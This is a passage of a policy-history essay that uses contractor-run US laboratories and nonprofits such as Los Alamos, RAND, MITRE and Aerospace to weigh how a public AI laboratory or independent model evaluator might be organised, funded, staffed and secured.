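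Staff moved from university employment to the new companies. Those who transferred could choose a pension modelled on the university's or a retirement savings plan, while later recruits got only the savings plan. Both laboratories became more expensive to run because of higher operator fees, pension obligations, and the New Mexico state taxes that Los Alamos now had to pay (National Research Council, *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories*, 2012). With costs rising and budgets tight, Livermore laid off more than 400 permanent employees in 2008.

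Congress had asked for the study after current and former staff complained about morale and a possible decline in the science. C. Kumar Patel, the study's co-chair, told senators that one question was how far the change of operator had caused the problems (Patel, 2012). Managers agreed not to attend the open sessions that the committee held at both laboratories. Most people who complained about morale were describing the handover period or the Livermore layoffs.

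The National Research Council's *Broken Relationship* (2013), a chapter of the published study, collected more severe testimony. A senior scientist at Los Alamos said that taking a laptop home required three or four signatures, and that three world-class scientists had left his or her group because of the rules. A Livermore employee estimated that efficiency had fallen by at least half over twenty years, and that the decline had accelerated after the change of operator. These accounts show that experienced people were unhappy, but they do not establish how many left or how research was affected.

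The committee found little in the contracts that could have caused the extra paperwork, and even managers could not say where many of the rules came from. Scientists at Sandia, whose operator did not change in those years, also said that experiments were becoming harder to do, which suggests that much of the problem came from DOE or from the laboratories' own managers. DOE's inspections had become much stricter by 1990, when sixty-one inspectors spent five weeks at the university's unclassified Berkeley laboratory and produced a 700-page report.

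The new contracts created one clear risk for science. At Los Alamos and Livermore, about 70% of the fee depended on yearly ratings, and only 6 to 10% of that part depended directly on the quality of science and engineering. The committee warned that, where trust had broken down, managers might concentrate on safety, security and administration because those earned most of the money. The three laboratory directors convinced the committee that they still put the public interest first, though they had a strong incentive to say so because their companies earned the fees.

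The new operator got "great marks on science" from the government but lost a contract extension because of poor marks for operations, according to a newspaper report reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the laboratory. These ratings do not show a collapse in research, but they are not a substitute for an independent comparison of research before and after 2006. The same report cites Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who has studied weapons scientists since the 1980s. In 2011 he argued that officials had replaced the university because they wrongly believed that Los Alamos had a careless culture.

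The University of California remained a partner, so these years provide little evidence about what happens when a laboratory loses its university altogether. They provide better evidence of how much staff value their terms of employment. Hanford's handover in 1946 went smoothly and kept almost the whole workforce on similar terms. At Los Alamos and Livermore, the government changed the employer, the retirement benefits for new staff and the operator's incentives at the same time, while budgets were under pressure.

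### What a university could offer an AI laboratory

In 1943 a university contract was a normal way for a physicist to do secret work. Today most leading AI researchers work for companies. A sponsor that followed the Army's reasoning would look for an employer its recruits already trusted, which for many of them would be an AI company. A university might appeal to researchers who want to publish or who distrust commercial pressure, but it would pay them much less.

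Universities also have little computing power. New York's Empire AI, a computing centre that several universities share, started in 2024 with a budget of about $400 million, and Microsoft plans to spend more than that every day in 2026. This need not disqualify a university, because the government would buy the chips for a government-owned laboratory. Los Alamos started with particle accelerators from Harvard, Wisconsin and Illinois. Inexperience is a more serious problem, because no university trains frontier models today, whereas in 1943 the University of California was no less experienced than any other candidate.

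A university is therefore a poor choice to run a laboratory that trains frontier models, but a plausible one for a laboratory that tests them or studies how to control them. It has no model to sell, and it could train the evaluators that the government lacks. But many professors advise AI companies or take their grants, so the sponsor would need to know about those ties and exclude professors from tests that affect the companies backing them. The 1996 committee's finding about classified work suggests using two sites. A closed site would hold unreleased models and dangerous test results, and students could study public models at an open site and publish their findings.

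Whether a university's name made a laboratory more legitimate would depend on the university's powers. The University of California's strongest powers were choosing the directors and declining to renew the contract. It always renewed, even after most of the professors who voted asked it not to. It had no formal way to object to a programme, and its presidents did not want to object. The public could reasonably have taken the university's name to mean that academics were supervising the weapons work, but for most of the period they were not. The legitimacy the name gave was therefore largely unearned, although Browne's refusal to dismiss his staff shows that university employment could sometimes protect people.

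An AI laboratory could have the kind of board of overseers that DOE rejected. Its members would need clearances, access to test results, and the right to send objections to Congress, and the university would need to publish the conditions under which it would leave. The university could also hold a binding faculty vote before signing the contract. A sponsor might again refuse to let its operator question the programme, and a university that signed anyway would be in the position Underhill described in 1947.

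A consortium could spread the burden. In 1989 a nonprofit corporation formed by several universities ran Brookhaven, and two members of the Jendresen committee wanted to consider a separate corporate body for the weapons laboratories. Such a corporation could hire its own expert staff and spare each university's leaders much of the distraction, but the members might supervise it even less closely than a single university would. Supervision also takes staff. Before 1992 one scientist and a secretary in the University of California president's office handled the laboratories. A decade later the office had more than twenty people doing this, and the university's auditor visited Los Alamos 42 times in one year.

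## Removing conflicts of interest: how RAND, MITRE and Aerospace were spun out

After World War II, the Air Force relied on some aircraft companies for advice, even though they made weapons and might steer it towards their own products. The University of California did not have this conflict of interest because it did not manufacture weapons. Between 1948 and 1960 the Air Force helped to set up three nonprofit corporations, RAND, MITRE and Aerospace, so that the people who advised it on weapons, or supervised their development, would not work for a company that made them.

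### RAND leaves Douglas Aircraft

General Henry Arnold, commander of the Army Air Forces, wanted to keep some of the scientists who had worked for the military during the war. In October 1945 his planners concluded that civil service pay would not attract them, that few would want to work directly under officers, and that a university would not want such a secret project. An existing company could at least start quickly. In March 1946 the Army Air Forces gave Douglas Aircraft of Santa Monica, California, a $10 million contract for Project RAND, which would conduct research on intercontinental warfare. Arnold was close to the company's president, whose daughter had married one of Arnold's sons. Project RAND delivered its first report, a preliminary design for a satellite, that May.

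*A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes what went wrong with Project RAND at Douglas. The Air Force expected the whole industry to cooperate with the project, which gave subcontracts to Boeing and Northrop, but other manufacturers distrusted a research group that belonged to a competitor. Douglas believed that officials, anxious to look fair, were withholding contracts it would otherwise have won. It was therefore willing to give up the group.

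RAND became an independent nonprofit on 14 May 1948. The Air Force contract moved to it on 1 November according to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*, or 4 November according to the Office of Technology Assessment. About 300 employees moved from Douglas. The new nonprofit had no shareholders to supply capital, so the Ford Foundation made an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan, which together gave RAND $1 million in working capital. The foundation enlarged its loan in 1952 so that RAND could diversify, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. RAND's charter also gave the foundation, rather than the Air Force, the right to distribute RAND's assets if it closed.

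No statute followed, but by 1948 industry and the Defense Department widely accepted that a large manufacturer should not own an organisation that did studies for the government. RAND applied the principle more strictly than the Air Force wanted, refusing to take part in any analysis that might lead to a contract for a particular company. A 1952 internal Air Force study criticised this policy as isolating RAND from real weapons development. The Air Force still needed somebody independent to compare companies' proposals and check their work.

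### SAGE and the founding of MITRE

MIT founded Lincoln Laboratory in 1951, at the request of the Air Force, Army and Navy, to work on air defence. Gallo dates it to the Second World War, probably confusing it with the Radiation Laboratory, MIT's wartime radar group, which had closed by 1951. RAND had studied air defence from 1948, but the Air Force decided that RAND's kind of research would not produce a working system on schedule.

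Lincoln's answer was the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. It connected radars, communications and control centres to the aircraft and missiles that would intercept Soviet bombers, and it was one of the first systems to use a digital computer for real-time control. Once the design was settled, somebody had to make equipment from many manufacturers work together at sites across the continent. MIT regarded this as outside the laboratory's scientific mission. The Air Force had too few engineers to do it, and feared a conflict of interest if it hired a company.

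In 1958 it therefore arranged for a new nonprofit, the MITRE Corporation, to take over Lincoln's Computer Systems Division and the job of putting SAGE into operation. MITRE's first contract was with the Air Force office responsible for integrating air defence. Its original charter allowed the President to decide who would receive its assets if it closed. Unlike Douglas, MIT had no product to favour. The Air Force wanted to avoid the conflict of interest it expected if it gave the work to industry.

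RAND had already been through a similar separation. Its psychologists had studied how teams run complex machines under stress, and the Air Force turned their work into a training programme for air defence crews. The division that ran the training, and later supported SAGE, grew to twice the size of the rest of RAND. RAND spun it off in December 1957 as the System Development Corporation. It was first proposed as a profit-making company, but the Air Force rejected this because of possible conflicts of interest.

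### Ramo-Wooldridge and the Aerospace Corporation

In February 1954 an Air Force committee reported that the United States could develop an intercontinental missile by 1960. Many companies would make the parts, and the Air Force wanted one organisation that made none of them to do the *systems engineering*, which meant specifying each part, making sure they worked together and overseeing the manufacturers' technical work. It chose Ramo-Wooldridge, a young engineering company, and gave it access to the government's plans and the manufacturers' confidential data. The first Atlas missile launched in June 1957, and the programme had its first successful flights before the end of the year.

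Ramo-Wooldridge's contract barred it from supplying hardware. But its financial backer, Thompson Products, made car and aircraft parts and had no such clause in its contracts. The two companies merged in 1958 to form TRW, and the missile engineers became a separate, wholly owned subsidiary, Space Technology Laboratories (STL). A manufacturer that showed its designs to STL was now showing them to a subsidiary of a potential competitor.

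Committees in both houses of Congress investigated between 1957 and 1959. In September 1959 a House subcommittee recommended turning STL into a nonprofit like RAND. TRW refused to give it up, so the Air Force asked a committee of private citizens to found a new corporation to do the same work.

The Aerospace Corporation was founded in California on 3 June 1960 with no staff and no buildings. Within a week it had a $1 million contract and an advance of $5 million, so it did not need a foundation's loan. It had 15 employees at the end of its first month, 126 a week later and more than 1,700 after six months. Three-quarters of them came from STL. Aerospace bought its first buildings from STL and paid STL under a subcontract to continue the work until Aerospace could take over. A witness told the House Appropriations Committee that the government could not have set up such an organisation internally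 in the time available.

The Air Force then required the missile manufacturers, by contract, to give Aerospace access to their facilities, staff and information. It also insisted that the government receive Aerospace's assets if the corporation closed. These two provisions gave the sponsor much more control than it had over RAND. By the end of 1962 Aerospace employed 4,275 people, about a third of them scientists and engineers.

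### Organizational conflicts of interest

American procurement lawyers now recognise three kinds of organizational conflict of interest, and the missile programme could have produced all of them. A contractor has *unequal access to information* if its government work lets it see things, such as a competitor's costs, that would help it win a later contract. It can set *biased ground rules* if it helps write the specification for something that it or its parent wants to sell. It has *impaired objectivity* if it must judge its own work or a related company's. None of these requires proof that anyone behaved badly, because an agency can rarely tell whether a recommendation was honest.

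An agency can bar the adviser from the later contract, hire a different adviser, or accept the conflict and try to contain it, for example by separating the adviser's staff and files from the rest of the company. The Air Force tried to contain a conflict in 1957, when it hired Melpar, a manufacturer of test equipment, to run an office that would assess the feasibility of new weapons. Melpar kept the office's staff physically and organisationally separate, but other companies and the Air Force's own research command still objected. The Air Force asked RAND to take over the office. RAND suggested using the Air Force's in-house analysts, who numbered about 200, but the Air Force doubted that they would be objective or responsive enough. RAND then helped found another nonprofit, ANSER, in July 1958, with some of Melpar's staff.

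The missile manufacturers' main protection against TRW had been a promise that covered only part of the new company, so it is not surprising that the government came to prefer complete separation. By 1962 officials widely accepted that a company hired to give technical advice should not compete to develop or supply any major item it had advised on. The present FFRDC rules go further. They require a centre to be free of organizational conflicts of interest, whereas an ordinary contractor can often keep its work by mitigating them.

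Conflicts can also come back through individual employees. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that several universities founded to advise the Secretary of Defense's office, drew criticism in the early 1960s because some of its staff were on loan from industry. In 2015, Congress ordered the Defense Department to review the unfair advantages that technical advisers, including FFRDCs, might gain in defence programmes. Gallo reports that the GAO found in 2019 that all five of the department's study and analysis centres had conflict-of-interest policies in line with the rules. That finding does not show whether the centres' advice had ever favoured anyone.

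### The Bell Report

The government needs to be able to recognize when its advisers are wrong, even if they have no conflict of interest. In July 1961 President Kennedy asked for a review of research contracting, which his budget director, David Bell, led. The Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962) became known as the Bell Report. Federal research spending had grown from about $100 million a year in the late 1930s to more than $10 billion, and companies, universities and other outside institutions did over 80% of the work.

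Bell and his colleagues, who included the Secretary of Defense and the head of NASA, wanted this reliance on outsiders to continue. But they argued that because the research served public purposes, its management had to be "firmly in the hands of full-time Government officials" who answered to the President and Congress. These officials would need to weigh specialists' advice, choose the work and the people to do it, set the cost and judge the results. An official who cannot do these things has to accept the contractor's recommendations, so the contractor makes the decision whatever the contract says. Contractors also had a reason to recommend more of their own work. A company that won a research contract gained knowledge and a head start in competing for the production orders that followed.

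The group found a "serious trend" towards weaker government laboratories, partly because contractors were hiring the people the laboratories needed. The nonprofits also competed for these people. Aerospace hired some of its senior managers from the Naval Research Laboratory, although most of its technical staff came from industry. Bell wanted to improve jobs in government while leaving contractors free to grow. He proposed that agencies give their own laboratories harder and more important projects, remove layers of review, let laboratory directors make more decisions and pay scientists salaries closer to those in industry. Kennedy (1962) sent the report to Congress with a letter urging federal pay reform that session, and Congress passed a pay law in October.

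A subcommittee of the Defense Science Board (1962), which advises the Pentagon, mostly agreed with Bell's conclusions. The House Appropriations Committee had been much harsher the year before. It called many contracts with nonprofits "merely a subterfuge" for avoiding civil service pay scales, and noted that agencies had not reduced their own staff as the nonprofits grew. The committee argued that the government should remove employees who could not do their jobs.

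The committee was right that the nonprofits got around government rules, since a witness had told it that those rules would have prevented anyone from setting up Aerospace inside the government in time. But removing weak staff would not by itself have attracted better ones, which is why Bell wanted higher pay. Bell's argument is harder to apply than it sounds, because an agency that keeps enough experts to judge a contractor has to give them interesting work, and it may have to take that work from the contractor.

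### Dependence on one customer

Separating an adviser from a manufacturer removed the manufacturer's influence but not the funder's. RAND declined to support the Air Force's case for the B-70, a proposed supersonic bomber. In 1961 the initial budget halved RAND's funds, to $7 million. The Defense Department's final request to Congress restored the money, but relations remained difficult for years. Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who left that year to found his own institute, complained that RAND was becoming a captive of its client.

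The Army went further with the Operations Research Office, which Johns Hopkins University ran for it. The Army wanted the office's director, Ellis Johnson, removed. The university refused, which protected Johnson for a time but led the two sides to end the contract in 1961. The Army set up a new nonprofit, the Research Analysis Corporation, which took over the office's staff, leases and research programme without Johnson. About a decade later the Army withdrew its support from this corporation too and formed its own analysis agency.

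The centres had some protection from pressure by their sponsors. The Air Force had deliberately left RAND in California, away from daily requests. Congress later funded part of the work through separate lines in the defence budget, so the officials who received a study did not always decide the budget of the people who wrote it. The sponsor still proposed the amount. In 1993, the panel that set the priorities and budget of Project Air Force, RAND's centre for the service, consisted of 11 generals and two senior civilians.

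RAND's strongest defence was to find other customers, which made it harder to punish. As it took on more than a dozen clients, its original Air Force contract fell from 95% of its budget to 68%. But some of the new work was for the Secretary of Defense's office, which often disagreed with the Air Force. The Air Force concluded that RAND was no longer its confidential adviser, and RAND lost some of the trust that had given it access. Between 1963 and 1973 the number of RAND staff on Air Force work fell from perhaps 900 to about 400.

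### Growth and the complaints of private firms

Organisations set up for one task seldom close when they finish it. MITRE began with SAGE, signed a contract for civilian air traffic control in 1959, started working for NASA in 1966, and had a customer in Britain by 1973. Its revenues in 1994 were almost $600 million. Critics saw this as growth for its own sake, and they had some grounds, since a nonprofit's staff and managers want to keep their jobs. But much of the new work, such as air traffic control, used the same skills as air defence, and the government encouraged some of it. In 1969 Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, urged the centres to take more civilian work so that the public would benefit from military research.

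Congress responded mainly by limiting spending. In 1961 the House Appropriations Committee judged Aerospace's salaries, overheads and planned staff excessive, so it cut the company's funding and set a ceiling. Congress placed a ceiling on all the centres in 1964 and enforced it from 1967. A long House investigation of Aerospace in 1964 and 1965 covered its buildings, fee, salaries and sick leave, but did not evaluate its technical performance. Aerospace then had to get congressional approval before buying property. These controls limited costs but did not show whether the work was good, which was Bell's question.

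The ceilings did not keep up with inflation, so the centres had to dismiss staff or look for customers outside the Defense Department. By 1975, 37% of professional hours at MITRE and 46% at RAND went to non-defence work, and companies accused the centres of poaching business. A reorganisation in 1976 moved much of MITRE's and RAND's defence work into separate units and told Aerospace to give up its outside customers. This is why RAND and MITRE now operate FFRDCs but are not FFRDCs themselves. The number of Defense Department centres fell from 43 in 1961 to six in 1978, though most of those that lost the status survived in some other form.

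The complaint about competition is as old as the centres. On 2 June 1960, the day before Aerospace was founded, critics in the Congressional Record described such bodies as nationalised industry that competed with private enterprise while receiving a subsidy and paying no tax. Companies also called the systems engineers "piratic employers" of scarce staff. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the first charge could not be entirely refuted, because the government had created the centres precisely to do work without market pressure. By the 1990s many profit-making consultancies used methods the centres had invented, and some people thought the centres had outlived their purpose.

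The centres and their supporters reply that a sponsor is not allowed to give them work that a company could do as effectively. That rule works only if it is enforced, and the Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that busy officials might sometimes use a centre because it was quicker or easier than a competition, which can take months. A better reply is that the centres have access to competing companies' confidential designs, which gives the government a view of the whole field. The centres can also keep a team of specialists together for years, while a company that loses a contract has to move its people to other work.

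As evidence of its value, Aerospace claimed in the mid-1990s that it had overseen 71 consecutive launches over seven years without a major failure, while one in six commercial launches failed. This comparison does not isolate the effect of Aerospace's oversight, because the government's rockets also differed from commercial ones in design, budget and tolerance for delay. Official reviews of the centres have differed. In 1976 a Defense Science Board task force found the centres' work good and their salaries reasonable, and called the ceilings outdated. In 1997 another task force of the board concluded that the lack of competition for much of the centres' work was unjustified.

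### Separating the roles of an AI company

A frontier AI company holds several roles that the Air Force eventually separated. It builds models, tests them for dangerous abilities against thresholds it wrote itself, and decides whether they are safe to release. It also advises officials and legislators on the rules, as Anthropic has done by supporting a draft bill on when regulators could block a release. It sells models to the government, including the Defense Department.

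| Role | Conflict with the company's other roles | Could another body do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Building models | The reason for the conflicts elsewhere | The company would keep this |
| Rating their danger | A bad rating delays the company's own product | Yes, as a second rating, because the company would still test during training |
| Advising on rules | The company may favour limits that its own models already meet | Partly, since companies would still be free to lobby |
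| Selling to the government | Advice on what to buy may favour what the company sells | Yes, if advisers could not bid |

AI companies resemble TRW only in some respects. STL judged other companies' work and read their secrets, while an AI company normally judges its own models and has no access to a competitor's. The main conflict today is therefore impaired objectivity. Hiring an AI company to test rival models would add the conflict of unequal access, and a company that ran a federal AI site would have conflicts of its own. Lobbying is outside the rules on organizational conflicts, which cover government contracts. A bar on bidding could also deprive the government of its best adviser or its best supplier, because few companies can build frontier models.

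Rating the danger of AI models is the most promising role to move out of the companies, and several people propose giving it to an FFRDC. TRW's refusal suggests that an AI company might not give up its safety testers. A sponsor could then follow the Air Force's example by founding a new body, offering jobs to the companies' staff and paying the companies to help until the new body was ready. The companies would still need their own testers, just as STL's engineers would have had to check their work whoever owned STL, so the new body would provide a second opinion.

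A testing body spun out of an AI company would lose much of its access. Testers inside a company can examine the training data, try unfinished versions of a model and question the people who trained it. Aerospace got comparable access to the missile makers through contract clauses, which worked because the Air Force was paying for the missiles. An AI company with mostly private customers could refuse similar clauses and stay in business. However, the new body could compare models from several developers, which no company's own testers can do.

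The loss of skill would happen more slowly. Aerospace started with experienced engineers and stayed up to date because it worked on one missile after another. AI testers who left a company would soon fall behind on its newest training methods and internal tools. A tester who does not know how to get the best performance from a model may report that it lacks a dangerous ability when it has one. Short staff exchanges would keep the testers current but would repeat the problem of the borrowed employees at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Recruitment would also be harder because many AI researchers own shares in their employers and would have to sell them to join the new body.

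The new body's funding could also bring back the conflict. RAND's start-up money came from a foundation that did not sell aircraft. A gift from an AI company, or from a donor with wealth in AI shares, would give the evaluator an interest in the results. Federal money avoids this, but an evaluator whose only sponsor was the Defense Department could expect the same treatment as RAND received over the B-70 if it failed a model the department wanted. In 1967 the University of Rochester agreed to run the Navy's analysis centre only if the centre could spend 23% of its budget on research of its own choosing. An AI evaluator could ask for similar terms, so that it could test a model its sponsor would rather not have tested.

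## Recruiting and paying the staff

In 1960 the Aerospace Corporation hired most of its engineers from the missile subsidiary it was replacing, and they probably lost little by moving. A public AI laboratory would have to recruit from companies that pay their staff largely in shares, and those shares are now worth a great deal.

### What contractor status allows

A federal agency normally has to advertise a post, rank the applicants by set criteria and pay the person it hires within a fixed grade. Pay for most federal employees is capped a little below $200,000 a year, however scarce their skills are. The operator of a contractor-run laboratory can approach one person, negotiate a salary and make an offer within days.

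Contractor status also makes it easier for people to come and go. A professor can take leave to work at a laboratory for two years, and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets agencies borrow FFRDC staff for temporary federal posts. Investments are also less of an obstacle. Some leading researchers own equity in private companies, as the Federation of American Scientists notes in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. A criminal statute bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own shareholdings, but it does not cover a contractor's staff. The FFRDC rules on conflicts of interest still bind the centre, however. A researcher who kept shares in an AI company could perhaps work on the centre's computer security, but should not rate the models of that company or its rivals.

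### The limits that remain

Congress limits how much of a contractor employee's pay the government will reimburse. A 2013 law set the limit at $487,000 a year and tied it to an index of employment costs. *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (White House, 2024) puts the limit at $671,000 for 2025. The official figure for 2026 was late, so *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026* (Shire and Buchanan, 2026) calculates it from the index as $695,000. The limit covers salary, bonuses and deferred pay combined. An operator may pay more, but it must cover the excess itself. Agency heads can approve narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills the government needs.

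Auditors can reject a salary even below the limit if it seems unreasonable for the job and the market. DOE has itself approved higher salaries, as it did at the University of California's laboratories. Under long-standing cost rules, the government does not reimburse pay that depends on changes in a company's share price, and a nonprofit operator has no shares to give.

Congress also sets a yearly ceiling on staff time at Defense Department centres. If the department wanted 500 AI researchers at its centres, it would have to persuade Congress to raise the ceiling or cut 500 staff years from other work. The ceiling does not apply to centres that DOE or the Commerce Department sponsors.

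### What laboratories and AI companies pay

Advertised salaries for research staff at the national laboratories, RAND and MITRE mostly fall between about $100,000 and $250,000. As a rough check, the Software Engineering Institute, which Carnegie Mellon University runs for the Defense Department, has about 700 staff and spends about $130 million a year. That is about $186,000 per employee, which also covers buildings and computers, so the average salary must be well below that.

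The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor an AI centre, partly because of this competition for staff. It says that new PhDs at AI companies frequently earn twice the cap on most federal salaries, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. That would be roughly $400,000 and $1 million. Newer figures put average pay at the leading companies above $1 million, at least as the companies account for it. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million across about 4,000 employees in 2025, Fortune (2026) reports. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 people in three months, or about $1.29 million each per year. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*, a Swedish business report on the 2025 accounts of OpenAI's London office, calculates an even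 higher average of £2.3 million (about $3.1 million) for the office's 110 employees, two-thirds of it in shares.

These averages overstate what an ordinary employee earns, because a few people hold very large awards and Anthropic's figure also includes payroll taxes and benefits. Without equity, Anthropic spends about $460,000 per employee per year, a little over twice the federal cap. This is consistent with the Federation's claim about new PhDs but does not confirm it, because the filing does not list new graduates separately.

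The Anthropic figure also leaves out the cost of *restricted stock units*, shares that employees receive after a period of service. By 30 June the company had not begun recording this expense, and it planned to start only after listing on the stock market. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* puts the expense still to be recorded for these units at $23.7 billion, over an average of about 2.1 years. Spread evenly, that would add about $2 million a year for each employee.

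The 2025 reimbursement limit would have covered less than 4% of the pay of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He received $17.96 million that year, of which $654,167 was salary, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. His salary alone was just under the limit. The finance chief, who received no new shares that year, was paid about $49,000 more than the limit.

### A payroll for 500 researchers

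If a sponsor wanted 500 researchers at a national laboratory, an average salary of $180,000 plus 40% for benefits and payroll taxes would come to $252,000 each. Both numbers are assumptions, and they are generous compared with the Software Engineering Institute's spending. The table compares the result with the other figures.

| Basis | Yearly cost per person | Yearly cost of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Software Engineering Institute, all costs | $186,000 | $93 million |
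| National laboratory, assumed pay and benefits | $252,000 | $126 million |
| Anthropic, without equity | $460,000 | $230 million |
| Reimbursement limit for 2026, if everyone reached it | $695,000 | $348 million |
| Anthropic, with equity but no restricted stock units | $1.29 million | $646 million |
| OpenAI's London office, with equity | $3.1 million | $1.5 billion |

Matching Anthropic's average pay would cost about five times as much as paying national laboratory rates. The extra $520 million a year is a lot for a laboratory, but a sponsor that could afford a frontier computing cluster could also afford the researchers.

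Anthropic's average cash pay is well below the reimbursement limit, so the limit would not stop a laboratory from matching it. Auditors or political opposition might, because the laboratory would be spending nearly twice as much on an AI researcher as on one of its physicists. Congress cut Aerospace's funding in 1961 over salaries it thought excessive. An operator could not match Anthropic's equity under the present rules.

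Most researchers who moved would also give up shares already promised to them. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*, Anthropic's staff and other service providers held unvested restricted stock units for 1.03 billion shares. At the November listing price of $83, that is about $16 million per employee on average, though individual holdings vary widely. No salary that a government laboratory could offer would make up for that loss.

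Staff who have already sold their shares are a better prospect. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic's shareholders, including current and former employees, sold about $4.66 billion of shares in an organised sale in April. Eligible staff can sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading and another 35% after the company publishes its annual results. Some of them will soon be rich enough not to care much about salary. A laboratory might recruit a few dozen of them for a public purpose, provided they sold their remaining AI shares, but it could hardly rely on them to fill a staff of 500. OpenAI's staff have fewer chances to sell. Sam Altman said in September that the company would not list its shares in 2026.

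### Mission, publication and computing

The Federation of American Scientists argues that an FFRDC could attract researchers by offering freedom to publish, important scientific problems and public service. It says many senior people in industry have been looking for university posts despite drastically lower salaries. The federation gives no numbers and is advocating for a new centre, but its argument is plausible for people who study how models work or how to test them. A university link might also help attract them. People who mainly want to build the most capable models would still have good reason to stay at a company.

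The promise to let staff publish would also be hard to keep. Companies would not lend unreleased models to a centre whose staff could publish the details, and the government would want to keep some results on weapons secret. Before anyone is hired, the contract should state which kinds of work staff can publish and how quickly the sponsor has to review a paper.

The computing a laboratory must offer its researchers depends on its mission. The Federation puts the cost of training an industry-scale model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while testing existing models takes millions of dollars' worth of computing a year. A testing laboratory could therefore equip its researchers adequately on a modest budget. It could also let them compare unreleased models from several companies. A laboratory that trained frontier models would have to match the companies' computing clusters as well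 as their pay.

### Clearances and citizenship

An FFRDC takes time to set up before it can hire anyone. The Commerce Department's cybersecurity centre took 17 months, from a first public notice in April 2013 to a contract with MITRE in September 2014. By comparison, Anthropic grew from about 940 employees to 5,300 in the 21 months to September 2026, a net gain of 500 people about every ten weeks.

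Recruits for secret work need a security clearance. The investigation for a top secret clearance, or for DOE's equivalent, the Q clearance, often takes many months, and recruits cannot see the secret material until it ends. Laboratories usually give them unclassified work in the meantime. The delay matters more in AI than in weapons design, because a company may release several new models while a recruit waits.

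Clearances normally go only to US citizens, which would rule out many AI researchers. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the strongest of those working at American institutions, about 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree only roughly indicates citizenship, and some of these people have since become Americans, but a laboratory that hired only citizens would still lose a large share of the best candidates.

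Foreign citizens can do unclassified work at DOE laboratories, but the department must review them before granting access. Since April 2025 the law has also barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three nuclear weapons laboratories unless the Energy Secretary grants a waiver. Putting an AI centre inside one of those laboratories would therefore make recruitment much harder. The Federation expects much of the work at its proposed centre to be possible without classified information, though some staff might need clearances, for example to check whether a model could leak particular secrets. Having a small group with clearances and a larger group doing unclassified work would keep most of the jobs available to foreign researchers.

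### Layoffs when the sponsor cuts its budget

An operator that can hire quickly can also dismiss people quickly, because the rules that protect civil servants in a layoff do not cover its staff. The National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory until DOE renamed it in December 2025, dismissed at least 114 people in May 2025 and another 134 in February 2026. Together the two rounds cut about 7% of a workforce that had numbered more than 3,500, based on figures in CPR News' *National Lab of the Rockies, formerly NREL, lays off more than 130* (2026). The laboratory said it was adjusting to funding levels and "alignment with DOE priorities", according to CBS News' *Colorado's Congressional leaders decry another round of layoffs*.

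The White House had proposed a 75% cut to the DOE office that provides much of the laboratory's money, but Congress had cut the office's budget by only about 10%. A termination letter still listed "continued budget uncertainty" among the reasons, so staff can lose their jobs over a proposed cut even when Congress rejects most of it.

Other centres have also cut jobs since 2024. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory laid off about 1,400 people in three rounds between February 2024 and October 2025, and MITRE cut more than 400 jobs in Virginia in 2025 after agencies cancelled contracts. The operator of the Idaho National Laboratory dismissed probably fewer than 50 people in early 2026 (East Idaho News, *Another DOE contractor at INL reduces staff by about 50 employees*, 2026). Brookhaven laid off about 20 in July 2026, partly because its main particle collider had closed, and kept about 2,950 (MacGowan,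 *Brookhaven National Laboratory lays off about 20 workers*, 2026).

Most of these cuts were small compared with the workforce, and AI companies can also shrink or fail. But an AI company's staff receive shares in exchange for that risk, while laboratory staff have traditionally accepted lower pay partly for security. The FFRDC rule on continuous support does not guarantee anyone's job, but an AI centre could restore some of that security with several years of funding agreed in advance and a contract that guaranteed severance pay.

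### What the war supplied

The Manhattan Project recruited under conditions that a public AI laboratory could not reproduce. Most American scientists agreed that the United States had to defeat Germany and Japan, and many feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Today AI researchers disagree about whether China is an enemy, whether a race with it is wise, and whether their models should serve the military. Anthropic's refusal to accept the Defense Department's terms suggests that some would turn down the work even if the pay were equal.

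The wartime laboratories also had little competition for physicists. Universities had moved much of their research to war work, the government controlled wages, and young men outside essential jobs could be drafted. Los Alamos could broadly match what its recruits had earned before. Many of its senior scientists had believed in the mission, but they returned to universities within months of the war's end, once they had a choice.

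The Army gave secret work to scientists who were not yet citizens, including Enrico Fermi, who remained an Italian national until 1944 even though the United States had been at war with Italy. Today, a sponsor would need an exception to the clearance rules to have a Chinese citizen work on secret AI research.

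## Protecting secrets: security failures at contractor-run nuclear sites

The Army gave secret work at Los Alamos to foreign scientists, including Enrico Fermi and Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and British citizen who was spying for the Soviet Union. Serious security failures continued for decades at the laboratories and plants that contractors ran for the government, and a public AI laboratory would have most of the same weaknesses.

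### Soviet spies at Los Alamos

Fuchs arrived in August 1944 with a group of British scientists, and the following year he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Army had not investigated him because it relied on the British government, which had cleared him despite reports that he was a communist. At least three Americans at the laboratory also passed information to the Soviet Union: Theodore Hall, a physicist who was 19 when he began; David Greenglass, an Army machinist; and Oscar Seborer, an Army technician whom historians publicly identified only in 2019.

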